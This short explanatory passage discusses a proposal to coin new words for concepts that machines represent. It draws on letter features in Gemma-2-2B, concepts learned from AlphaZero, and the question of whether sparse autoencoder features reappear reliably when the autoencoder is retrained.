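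### The case for new words

In a 2025 position paper, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that existing words will never be enough to describe what machines represent. They propose inventing words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to convey precise information. As a demonstration, they taught a language model a new word that controls the length of its answers.

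The letter features in Gemma-2-2B offer some support for this view, because none of them corresponds exactly to a familiar concept such as "starts with b". But an existing phrase, such as "b near the start", can sometimes come close to describing one. Concepts that people can learn but can't easily describe, like those that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's example positions, are a stronger argument for new words.

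A new word would need a reliable meaning that people could learn from examples and test on new inputs. The number 1985 already labels a concept in the model by Schrodi and colleagues, but it becomes a useful word only if people can agree on which images it applies to. The concept should also reappear when someone retrains the SAE, or other researchers may find nothing for the word to refer to.
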